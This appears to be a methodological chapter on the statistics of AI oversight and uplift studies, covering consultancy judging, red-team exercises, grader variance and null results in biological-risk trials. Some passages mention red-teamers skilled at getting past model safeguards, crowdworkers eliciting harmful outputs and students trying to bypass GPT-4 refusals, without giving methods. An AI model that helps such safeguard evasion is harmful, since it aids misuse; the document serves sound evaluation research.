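Consultancy is useful for measuring the harm from an AI error because researchers choose at random whether the consultant argues for the right answer. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If every judge sees the same wrong output on a question, it will push them all in the same direction.

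In an example from Shi and colleagues, raters guessed which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched, and three unassisted raters correctly chose it. Three others saw candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, along with the rationale that the film question was out of place, and all three chose the other reply. The earlier conversation was hidden from everyone, so the rationale sounded reasonable.

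The same pattern appears across the study's 3,957 questions and 416 raters. With three raters voting on each question, overall accuracy was similar without AI (62.5%) and with Sonnet's candidate answers (61.7%). But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the others. Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of these changes. They also classified questions by the answer Sonnet gave on its own, which may not match the advice each rater saw.

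Shared errors weaken majority votes in particular. Suppose people get 65% of questions right unaided, a correct AI output raises this to 85%, a wrong one lowers it to 35%, and 80% of outputs are correct. The average judge with AI is then right 75% of the time. If judges' errors were independent, a majority of seven would be right 93% of the time. If all seven see the same output, the majority is right only 83% of the time. Larger panels do slightly worse, and their accuracy approaches 80%, because the majority of a large enough panel almost always agrees with the AI.

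In the earlier variance model, shared AI errors are part of the condition-by-task variation, V_CT, which adding judges does not reduce. On some questions the model is wrong nearly every time, and only a larger sample of questions averages this out. On others the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the judges happened to get the same bad output. Giving each judge a newly generated output averages out this second kind of error.

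### Twenty judges or sixty

A team that can collect 600 judgements could have 20 judges answer 30 questions each, or 60 judges answer 10 each. Both designs are counterbalanced, and each judge gets AI help on half of their questions.

The figures in the last example imply an average uplift of 10 points (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30). The uplift on a question is 50 points higher if the output is right than if it is wrong, so it has a standard deviation of 50 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 20 points, or a variance of 400. Suppose half of this comes from questions that the model tends to get wrong and half from the luck of the particular output. Suppose also that the uplift varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), and that the remaining variance of a single judgement is 1,500. With N judges and K questions,

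variance of the uplift = 100/N + 200/K + 200/K + 4 × 1,500/(NK)

(The first three numerators are variances of the uplift itself, so they correspond to 2 × V_CP and 2 × V_CT in the earlier formula.)

| Source of variance, in squared percentage points | 20 judges, 30 questions | 60 judges, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps some judges more than others | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| The model tends to be wrong on some questions | 6.7 | 20.0 |
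| The output shown happened to be right or wrong | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Remainder | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **28.3** | **51.7** |
| Standard error | 5.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Standard error with a fresh output for each judge | 4.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard error with unlimited judges and shared outputs | 3.7 points | 6.3 points |

Using 20 judges on 30 questions gives a more precise answer than using any number of judges on ten. Even so, the design with 20 judges would detect an uplift of 10 points only about 47% of the time, and the design with 60 judges on ten questions would detect it less than 30% of the time. An analyst who treated the 600 judgements in each design as independent would calculate the same standard error for both, 3.7 points.

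Fresh outputs reduce the third row of the table to 0.7 in both designs. The team could get about the same benefit by splitting the 20 judges into two groups and giving each group its own 30 questions, which also gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Splitting the judges may be easier if good questions are quick to write, but fresh outputs are better when experts must spend hours establishing each correct answer.

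Fresh outputs help more when the model's verdicts on the same sentence vary more. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times per sentence and defined its confidence as the share of valid outputs that agreed with the majority verdict. For each of the 280 sentences in the table, that share was at most 62%, so two random outputs would have given opposite verdicts almost half the time. On most of the other sentences, nearly all the outputs agreed, so fresh ones would have repeated the same mistakes.

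For each sentence in that study, Jain and colleagues picked the output that a scoring model rated highest among those with the majority verdict, and nearly all the assisted groups saw parts of it. If a real oversight system would select outputs this way, fresh outputs in the experiment should go through the same selection. Otherwise the experiment would measure uplift from a worse assistant.

### A plan for the analysis

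The main analysis should treat both judges and questions as random, usually in a logistic mixed model that lets the effect of AI vary between judges and between questions. The variation between questions then includes shared AI errors. If judges see different outputs on the same question, the analysis also needs a random term for each output, which applies only to judgements made with AI. The AI model is fixed, so the result does not show how another AI model would affect judges.

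Related questions should count as a group. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the 800 questions about preferred replies came from only 172 families of conversations. An AI model can also repeat one mistake across similar questions. Sonnet wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest messages about insider trading that the human panels judged correctly. Those 31 errors are much weaker evidence about deception in general than errors on 31 unrelated subjects would be.

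The counterbalanced design in the worked example is a good default for assignment, with the usual precautions against carry-over. If panels vote, each question also needs the same number of judgements in each condition. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unassisted answers per question on one dataset but only about three assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the AI help looked harmful when it wasn't. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of answers from one of the assisted groups. They found and corrected both errors. A team should compare missing answers across conditions before it looks at accuracy.

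Judges should record an answer to every question, along with a confidence rating for the ROC analysis. The team should save the exact AI output each judge saw. Confidence can rise without oversight improving. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. If judges answer both before and after they see the AI's help, judges without AI should also answer twice, spending a similar amount of time on the question before their second answer.

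As a check on the model, the team can resample judges and questions separately, with replacement, and recalculate the uplift each time. Shi and colleagues used this method for individual accuracy. On one set of fact-checking questions, where 30 raters saw candidate answers from the AI, the interval was 36% to 60%. For the votes of three-person panels on the same questions, they resampled only the questions, and the interval was 47% to 60%. Individual and panel accuracy are slightly different measures, but the first interval is probably wider largely because there were so few raters.

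The results should also include the AI's own accuracy on the same questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people two AI suggestions on questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%, so they added almost nothing to what it could do without them. They gained mainly by adopting its correct suggestions rather than by catching its errors. In a debate, the AI argues for both sides, so the baseline would be the same model's accuracy when asked directly.

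A study should report uplift separately for questions where the AI was right and where it was wrong, since a safety team cares most about whether people catch the AI's mistakes. With 30 questions and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the AI would be wrong on only about six. The team could deliberately include more wrong outputs, then weight the two results by how often the AI is right in normal use. It shouldn't include too many, because judges who notice that the AI is often wrong will trust it less than they would in practice, and the study would then underestimate the harm from its errors.

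## Analysing red-team exercises with teams, scenarios and graders

A red-team exercise often ends with a written plan that experts have to mark, whereas judges in an oversight experiment are usually either right or wrong. Red-team exercises also produce few results for the work involved. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest), published by RAND in 2024, describes an exercise in which 45 participants each spent up to 80 hours planning a fictional attack. Experts gave more than a hundred marks, but the participants worked in teams of three and each team wrote one plan, so the exercise produced only 15 results.

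### One result per team

Kahan and Morris (2013) say in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* that an analysis must allow for groups if outcomes and assignments to conditions are both correlated within a group. Both are correlated within a red team, because its members share one plan and either all have AI or all lack it. The data for the main analysis should therefore have one row per team.

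Participants' results can still be correlated if they are randomised individually but then work in teams. Each arm then needs several teams, as with laboratory rooms, and *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* makes the same point. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* covers designs in which only one arm has groups. A red-team exercise would have this structure if individuals with AI competed against teams without it. The analyst would then have to estimate the variation between teams in one arm and between individuals in the other.

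A single attempt is rarely the right unit of analysis either, because a team may try dozens of ways to get a model to answer, with each try building on the last. It is safer to analyse one outcome per team, chosen in advance, such as whether the team ever succeeded or how long it took to succeed.

The word "team" can also mislead when participants work individually. Gupta and colleagues call their 527 participants "red teams", but each person wrote a plan alone, so the person is the right unit of analysis in that study.

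### When a few people make most of the attempts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a much larger exercise, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from AI models. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. Crowdworkers on the main platform earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused one template with different words.

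Suppose an analyst pools all these attempts into one success rate. Each person then counts in proportion to their share of the attempts, and the result is only as informative about people in general as an exercise with this many equal contributors:

effective number of people = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If 50 people made 80% of the attempts and 274 people made the rest, the sum of each person's squared share is about 0.8²/50 + 0.2²/274 = 0.013, which is equivalent to 77 people contributing equally. The true figure is lower because the top 50 didn't contribute equally. Participants rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. If people's true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the pooled rate is at least 2.8 points, compared with 0.24 points if the attempts are treated as independent.

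Averaging each person's success rate avoids this, but gives a person with two attempts as much weight as one with five hundred. A mixed model is a compromise between the two. The researchers used one to estimate each attacker's skill and found that some were much more effective than others. Their comparisons between AI models hardly changed when they controlled for skill and for the most prolific attackers.

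A recent hacking exercise has the same problem on a smaller scale. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 security testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone worked alone for eight hours on their own copy of the same practice network. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. An exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, which is the probability that 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly.

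The sign test counts each pair once, however many security weaknesses its members found, so one productive person's findings aren't treated as many independent results. But it shows only the direction of the effect. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without, although the highest score came from someone without AI.

Yu and colleagues also counted attempts to test systems outside the authorised scope. People with AI made 505 and people without made 8, a ratio of 63 to 1. Four people made about 440 of the 505, and excluding them and their partners without AI lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. The average per person with AI was 25, with a standard error of about 10, but treating each attempt as independent would give a standard error of about 1. The number of people who made any such attempt is a steadier measure. It was 15 of 20 with AI and 2 of 20 without, or 11 of 16 and 2 of 16 after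 excluding the four pairs.

These results come from one network and one AI system. People with AI tended to follow similar routes through the network, so a different network or system could have raised or lowered all 20 of their scores together.

### RAND's exercise

RAND's exercise had 12 main teams and four scenarios, whose fictional attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models, A or B, from summer 2023. The organisers randomly assigned teams to scenarios and conditions. They suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Teams had seven weeks.

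Four biology experts marked each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts marked its operational feasibility on the same scale. The plan's overall score, which Mouton and colleagues call viability, is

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This geometric mean penalises a plan that fails on one side. Marks of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2. These are the 12 viability scores:

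| Scenario | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Average with AI minus internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 | +0.81 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | −0.22 |

Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning a biological attack. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to searching the web. Model B refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers.

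### Re-analysing the twelve scores

The published t-value of −0.49 matches an unequal-variance t-test that ignores the scenarios. Other reasonable analyses of the same 12 scores give similar intervals:

| Analysis | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal variances, scenarios ignored (RAND's test) | 0.46 | 9.5 | −1.25 to 0.80 |
| Equal variances, scenarios ignored | 0.55 | 10 | −1.44 to 0.99 |
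| Scenarios as blocks, AI as one condition | 0.46 | 7 | −1.32 to 0.87 |
| Scenarios as blocks, models A and B as separate conditions | 0.44 | 6 | −1.29 to 0.85 |
| Scenarios random | 0.37 | 3 | −1.41 to 0.97 |

All of these intervals are consistent with AI lowering scores by more than a point or raising them by most of a point. Giving each of the 36 team members their team's score, and wrongly treating those scores as independent, would produce a much narrower interval, from −0.72 to 0.28. That would seem to rule out an uplift of even a third of a point, although the analysis uses no extra information.

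With RAND's test, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, but that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If the true effect were 1.0, the result would have been significant only about half the time.

They also underestimate how many teams it would take to detect a difference of 0.22. They put it at ten times as many, but with 120 teams and the same spread of scores, that difference would have a p-value of about 0.12. Reaching significance at the 5% level would take about 16 times as many teams, and 80% power would take about 33 times as many, or 400 teams. Nobody needs to detect an effect that small, but even a half-point effect would require about 80 teams.

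The average also combines two quite different models. For model A alone, the difference from the internet was +0.12, with an interval from about −1.8 to 2.0, so we can conclude very little about that model from the exercise. Its users scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility (p = 0.14) and 0.50 lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.68). The viability score does not show this split, though with four teams per condition the split could easily be due to chance.

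### Why blocking by scenario gained so little

Every scenario appeared in both conditions, so including scenarios as blocks removes differences in their difficulty and should make the estimate more precise. But the blocked intervals are slightly wider than the interval from RAND's test.

Part of the reason is that RAND's test benefited from an unusually consistent group. The four internet-only scores had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.99 for the eight AI scores. The unequal-variance test uses the first figure directly, but four scores give only a rough estimate of how much such plans vary, with a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of about 0.3 to 2.2.

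The blocked analyses are best compared with the equal-variance test, because they also assume equal variances. With AI treated as one condition, blocking lowers the standard error from 0.55 to 0.46, as much as adding about five teams would. This fits Kahan and Morris's rule. Assignments within a scenario were negatively correlated, because if one team had only the internet, the other two had to have AI. Ignoring such a correlation makes the interval too wide, whereas ignoring teams makes it too narrow.

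Blocking couldn't do much more than this because scenarios accounted for only about a third of the variation between plans in the same condition. The rest came from the teams and from chance. Estimating the scenario effects also uses up three degrees of freedom, which raises the cut-off from 2.23 to 2.36 standard errors and cancels some of the gain.

Treating the scenarios as random gives the smallest standard error, 0.37, but nearly the widest interval. This analysis uses only the four differences in the last column of the scores table, so the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

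A single team can also change the estimate substantially. In scenario 4, the only one in which AI teams did better on average, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise. Mouton and colleagues suspect that this team underperformed. Without scenario 4, the average difference would be −0.57 instead of −0.22. That doesn't justify dropping the scenario after seeing the scores, but it shows that a small average difference among 12 plans is weak evidence.

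Using a single scenario simplifies the analysis but narrows the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues used one scenario for each type of weapon, found material uplift only for radiological plans, and concluded that uplift depends on the domain. With one scenario per domain, however, the effect of the scenario can't be separated from the effect of the domain. The nuclear scenario also had a different kind of attacker and ten times the budget of the others.

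### The three extra teams

RAND added three more teams to scenario 3, all with access to AI. Two "crimson" teams had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of the 15 teams. A "black" team, skilled at getting past models' safeguards, joined after the main teams had struggled to get useful answers. It scored 5.24, the highest of the 15.

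Walsh (2024), in a critique of the exercise, takes this to mean that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model. Mouton and colleagues similarly attribute the black team's biology score mainly to its careful reading of the academic literature, not to the model.

This is plausible, but the exercise can't establish it. Each team wrote only one plan, so nobody can separate a team's ability from its luck on that plan. None of the extra teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar experience, so their scores don't measure uplift for people with that experience. The experts also marked the black team's plan differently.

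All eight experts gave the other 14 plans provisional marks, then met for two days to discuss them. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest mark explained their reasons first, followed by the expert who had given the highest. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final mark. The black team finished too late for this process, and only four experts marked its plan. Discussion lowered the other plans' marks by more than 0.5 on average. A similar drop would have brought the black team's score to about 4.7, below the best main team's 5.11.

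Discussion therefore changed scores by more than twice the difference between conditions. This doesn't bias the comparison among the 12 main teams if discussion lowered scores equally in both conditions, but it makes the black team's first place doubtful.

### Graders as a second set of readers

Graders are like radiologists who read the same scans. Each grader has a general level of strictness, opinions about particular plans and perhaps a preference for one condition's plans. An analysis needs to allow for all three to draw conclusions about how good the plans are, and not just about what these graders thought of them.

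Plan quality is harder to separate from grader leniency when each specialist panel marks a different aspect of the plan. RAND's internet-only plans averaged 4.13 for biology and 3.06 for operations. The plans may have been stronger on biology, or the biologists may have graded more leniently.

Gupta and colleagues asked both of their panels some of the same questions, and their answers sometimes differed widely. For biological plans made with AI, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. The threshold for concern was 4%. The team had decided to use the lower figure, so these plans fell below the threshold, but the operational experts' figure would have put them far above it. For radiological plans, both panels put the chance at 21%. Each average covers dozens of plans, so collecting more plans wouldn't settle the disagreement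 about biology.

Researchers often summarise agreement with kappa, which compares how often graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how successfully people had made an AI say something bad. Kappa was only 0.32, rising to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. In the hacking exercise, two experts used written definitions to rate the severity of 128 distinct findings and agreed on 115 of them, giving a kappa of 0.86.

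Clear definitions probably explain much of this gap, but a high kappa doesn't mean the ratings are correct. In the hacking exercise, each distinct finding received one severity rating, which applied to everyone who reported it. This is fair between participants, but a mistaken rating affects the score of everyone who reported that finding. Of the 128 findings, 58 were reported only by people with AI, so overrating those would have inflated the measured uplift. The kappa also doesn't cover the experts' earlier decisions about which claims were valid. They rejected about 26% of the claims from people with AI and 19% of the others.

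Agreement after a discussion is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because graders who have heard each other's reasons are no longer independent. A team that wants a discussion should save the provisional marks from before it and use those to measure how much graders differ.

### Separating graders from teams

To separate the variation between graders from the variation between teams, several graders must mark the same plans. These invented marks are for four plans from the same condition and scenario:

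| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Plan B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Plan C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan D | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The mean square for plans is the number of graders times the variance of the plan means, or 3 × 1.67 = 5. The mean square for graders is 4 × 0.75 = 3. The mean square for what remains, after subtracting both sets of differences, is 1. The variance components are then

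teams: (5 − 1)/3 = 1.33

graders' strictness: (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5

remainder: 1

Wen and Gallas (2021), in *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement*, use a fuller version of this model for medical measurements. They calculate limits of agreement from its variance components. These limits give the range that should contain 95% of the differences between two readers' measurements of the same case. In this example, the difference between two graders has a variance of 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, so the limits are about ±3.4 points, which is wide for a 9-point scale.

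The remaining variance combines a grader's lasting opinion of a particular plan with the grader's inconsistency. These can be separated only if some graders mark the same plan twice. Similarly, the team component combines ability with luck unless each team writes at least two plans.

Graders' strictness cancels out of the comparison between conditions if every grader marks every plan, but not if strict graders happen to get more of the AI plans. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, each biological plan went to at least two of 12 technical experts, who must have marked about 30 plans each on average. With so few experts, it is worth giving each one equal numbers of plans from every condition.

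### What a single grader hides

A grader who favours one condition's plans is a bigger problem than a strict grader. AI's polished prose may impress some graders and make others distrustful. Blinding helps only if graders can't guess which condition a plan came from. Staff in the study by Gupta and colleagues removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, but a model's style is harder to remove.

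Suppose this preference, measured in points of apparent uplift, has a variance of V_G between graders. With n teams per arm and J graders who mark every plan,

variance of the difference = 2 × [V_team/n + V_remainder/(nJ)] + V_G/J

Setting V_G to 0.5 and taking the other values from the example gives these standard errors:

| Graders per plan | 10 teams per arm | 20 teams per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
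| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0.52 | 0.37 |

With one grader and ten teams per arm, the analyst would calculate 0.68 instead of 0.98, because the grader's preference can't be distinguished from uplift. With three graders, a t-test on the plans' average marks would still give 0.58 instead of 0.71. The analysis needs a term that lets the effect of AI vary between graders, and enough graders to estimate that variation. The intervals for RAND's exercise were calculated without such a term, so they apply only to the eight experts who did the marking.

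A language model that marks every plan counts as one grader. Running it ten times on each plan reduces the random variation in its marks but not its bias. If it gives higher marks to fluent AI-written text, that bias will inflate the estimated uplift, and a larger exercise will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built a model grader for laboratory instructions and say its accuracy needs more rigorous study. Gupta and colleagues suggest letting AI give first marks for experts to check, after careful calibration against marks from people alone. Seeing the AI's mark first may bias all the experts in the same direction, so they should mark the calibration plans without seeing it.

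Those plans should come from both conditions, to check whether the model's marks differ from the experts' by the same amount with and without AI. If the gap between the model's mark and the experts' average has a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 plans from each condition would reliably detect a difference in that gap between conditions only if it were at least about 0.9 points. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take about 100 plans from each.

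## Judging whether a null result is informative

In RAND's study, teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower than teams without it (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help people plan a biological attack. The p-value can't support that conclusion by itself, because a trial far too small to detect any effect would usually produce a high p-value too.

To judge a null result, the reader first decides what uplift would be large enough to change a decision, and then checks whether the confidence interval includes it. If the whole interval lies below that uplift, the null result is informative, because it rules out any effect worth acting on. If the interval includes both zero and an uplift that matters, the trial is inconclusive. RAND's interval ran from −1.25 to 0.80 points on a nine-point scale, which gives some reassurance to a reader who would act only on a gain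 of a full point, but none to one who would act on half a point.

Whether the Active Site trial's null result is informative depends on the size of the effect to be ruled out. The interval for the ratio of success rates reached 2.62, so AI may have doubled novices' success. In percentage points, however, the interval runs from about −10 to +7. That rules out a rise of 15 points, which the median forecaster had expected and which METR gives as an example of a larger uplift. It also rules out the rise from 5% to 25% that respondents in the survey by Parry and colleagues associated with roughly double the risk of an outbreak. According to METR, several people lowered their risk estimates after seeing the result, which was reasonable for mid-2025 models, even though the trial had too little power to detect a doubling.

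This test works only if the interval is right. Ignoring the correlation between a person's answers can produce false alarms, but it can also make an uninformative null result look informative. In the earlier example of ten people per arm who each answer 20 questions, suppose both arms get half the answers right. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report an interval of about ±10 points and conclude that AI adds less than 15 points, but the correct interval is about ±27 points, which doesn't rule out a 15-point gain.

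### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the analyst starts by assuming that the effect of AI is at least as large as a chosen margin, rather than assuming no effect as in an ordinary significance test. If the data would be surprising under that assumption, the analyst concludes that the effect is smaller than the margin.

The full version consists of two one-sided tests, one for a harmful effect as large as the margin and one for a beneficial effect as large. A safety team usually needs only the test for uplift, which resembles the non-inferiority tests that drug companies use to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one. The test statistic is

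z = (margin − estimated uplift) / standard error

At the 5% level, the team can rule out the margin if z is above 1.645. This is the same as checking whether the upper end of the 90% interval lies below the margin. (The 95% interval is a slightly stricter check.)

For the Active Site trial, a version of this test suited to small counts gives a p-value below 0.001 for a margin of 15 percentage points. For a margin of a doubling in the success rate, the p-value is about 0.07 and the upper end of the 90% interval for the ratio of success rates is about 2.2, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out a doubling. Because a team could choose whichever margin gave the answer it wanted, it should register the margin before the trial and specify whether it is a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

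If AI makes no difference, ruling out an uplift as large as the margin takes about as many people as detecting an uplift of that size with a one-sided test. If AI helps a little, it takes more people, because the true uplift is closer to the margin. For example, a true uplift of half the margin halves that gap, so the trial needs about four times as many people. A developer whose model helps slightly may therefore need a very expensive trial to show that the uplift is below the margin.

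### Power calculated from the result

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the effect it observed. This adds nothing to the p-value, because it depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, since a repeat of the study would have an even chance of reaching significance if the true effect equalled the observed one. A p-value of 0.20 gives about 25%, and RAND's 0.64 gives about 8%. Every null result therefore has low observed power, even one from a huge trial of a model that provides no uplift.

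Power calculated for an effect chosen without looking at the result helps a reader judge how much a non-significant result should change their mind. Hong and colleagues call their power figures post hoc, but the odds ratios of 2 and 3 that they used did not come from their own estimate of uplift. They took only the success rate without AI from the trial.

Suppose, as before, that there is a 30% chance that AI doubles novices' success and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. The Active Site trial would miss a doubling 61% of the time, and would give a non-significant result 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A non-significant result therefore lowers the chance of a doubling from 30% to about 22%. If the 30% chance were instead for a rise of 15 percentage points, which the trial had about 80% power to detect, the same result would lower it to about 8%.

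The interval, once available, is a better guide than either calculation because it also reflects the size and direction of the observed difference. Power is most useful to someone planning a trial, or to someone who knows only that a result "wasn't significant".

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described what was then, to the company's knowledge, the largest human study of AI and biological risk information. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet.

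All 100 participants attempted the same five written tasks in random order. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific had written one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants had a five-hour supervised session, and only two ran out of time.

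An expert marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with AI. A second expert and a model then checked the marks. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants thought it was.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI warns that the gains in completeness may partly reflect the length of AI-written answers, because people who search the web don't write down everything they find. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

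OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, which makes 50 tests. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false positive. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001. No difference passed the corrected threshold, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

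A footnote adds that if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, without a correction for multiple tests, the difference would have been statistically significant.

### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote undermined the paper's reassuring message. He said the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and that OpenAI needed only one test because it had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

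OpenAI's headline was about whether GPT-4 helps at all, and a single test on each person's average score answers that better than separate tests of each task with a correction. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on every task by 0.6 standard deviations, and a person's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people per group, one test of the five-task averages at the 5% level would detect the effect about 93% of the time, while a test of a single task at the 0.001 level would detect it about 14% of the time. Averaging also deals with the correlation between a person's scores, because each person contributes only one number. Separate tests with a correction make sense for finding out which stages AI helps with.

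The footnote is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, though. OpenAI had five measures and two groups, so it could have tested ten totals, and accuracy stands out partly because it showed the largest gain. A correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and the footnote doesn't give the p-value. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by naming total accuracy as the main outcome before the study.

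In some of his other arguments, Marcus treats correlated results as independent. OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among experts the AI group was ahead on all five. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance put stronger participants in the AI group, that group would have an advantage on every task. If a person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the AI group would be ahead on all five by chance about one time in ten.

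Marcus also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. The ratio of the success rates is four, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 33, and he picked a large difference from several tasks.

He adds that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. No study can prove that the uplift is exactly zero, but a large enough one can show that it is too small to matter, which is enough for a safety decision. OpenAI's study wasn't large enough. "At most" is a claim about the upper end of an interval, which we can estimate roughly from the footnote. If the footnote refers to the experts, who gained most, their standard error was at most about 0.52 points, because the difference would not have been significant with a larger one. The 95% interval for their gain then lies somewhere within −0.2 to 1.9, and a gain of nearly two points on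 a ten-point scale may not be mild.

OpenAI acknowledged most of these problems. It wrote that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, and that missing a real danger could be much more harmful than a false positive. It interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information. Press reports gave more attention to the reassuring part of its message.

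The difference between experts' and students' gains is also hard to interpret. Experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. About 10% of students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of experts'. The gains differ by 0.63 points, but if each has a standard error of about 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

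### Ten people at Los Alamos

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested laboratory work instead of written answers, with a tenth as many people. Ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days. Anyone who failed could try again, and staff briefly helped people who were stuck.

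The size of the apparent uplift depends on which outcome the reader chooses:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −16 to +73 points |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −31 to +60 points |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −32 to +60 points |

The groups differ by one person on the confirmed result, which the paper defines as success, though the first row could support a headline that AI triples novices' success. Even if everyone succeeded with AI and 40% succeeded without it, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

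The Los Alamos researchers describe the study as a test of whether such trials are feasible. They found that the protocol was too easy. Most people without AI completed it, so a larger trial of the same protocol would have little room to detect uplift. The researchers suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit or mislabelled samples.

### Trials in developers' system cards

AI developers report some uplift trials in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as of July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

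With 8 to 10 people per group, a trial has 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average person with AI ahead of roughly nine in ten people without it.

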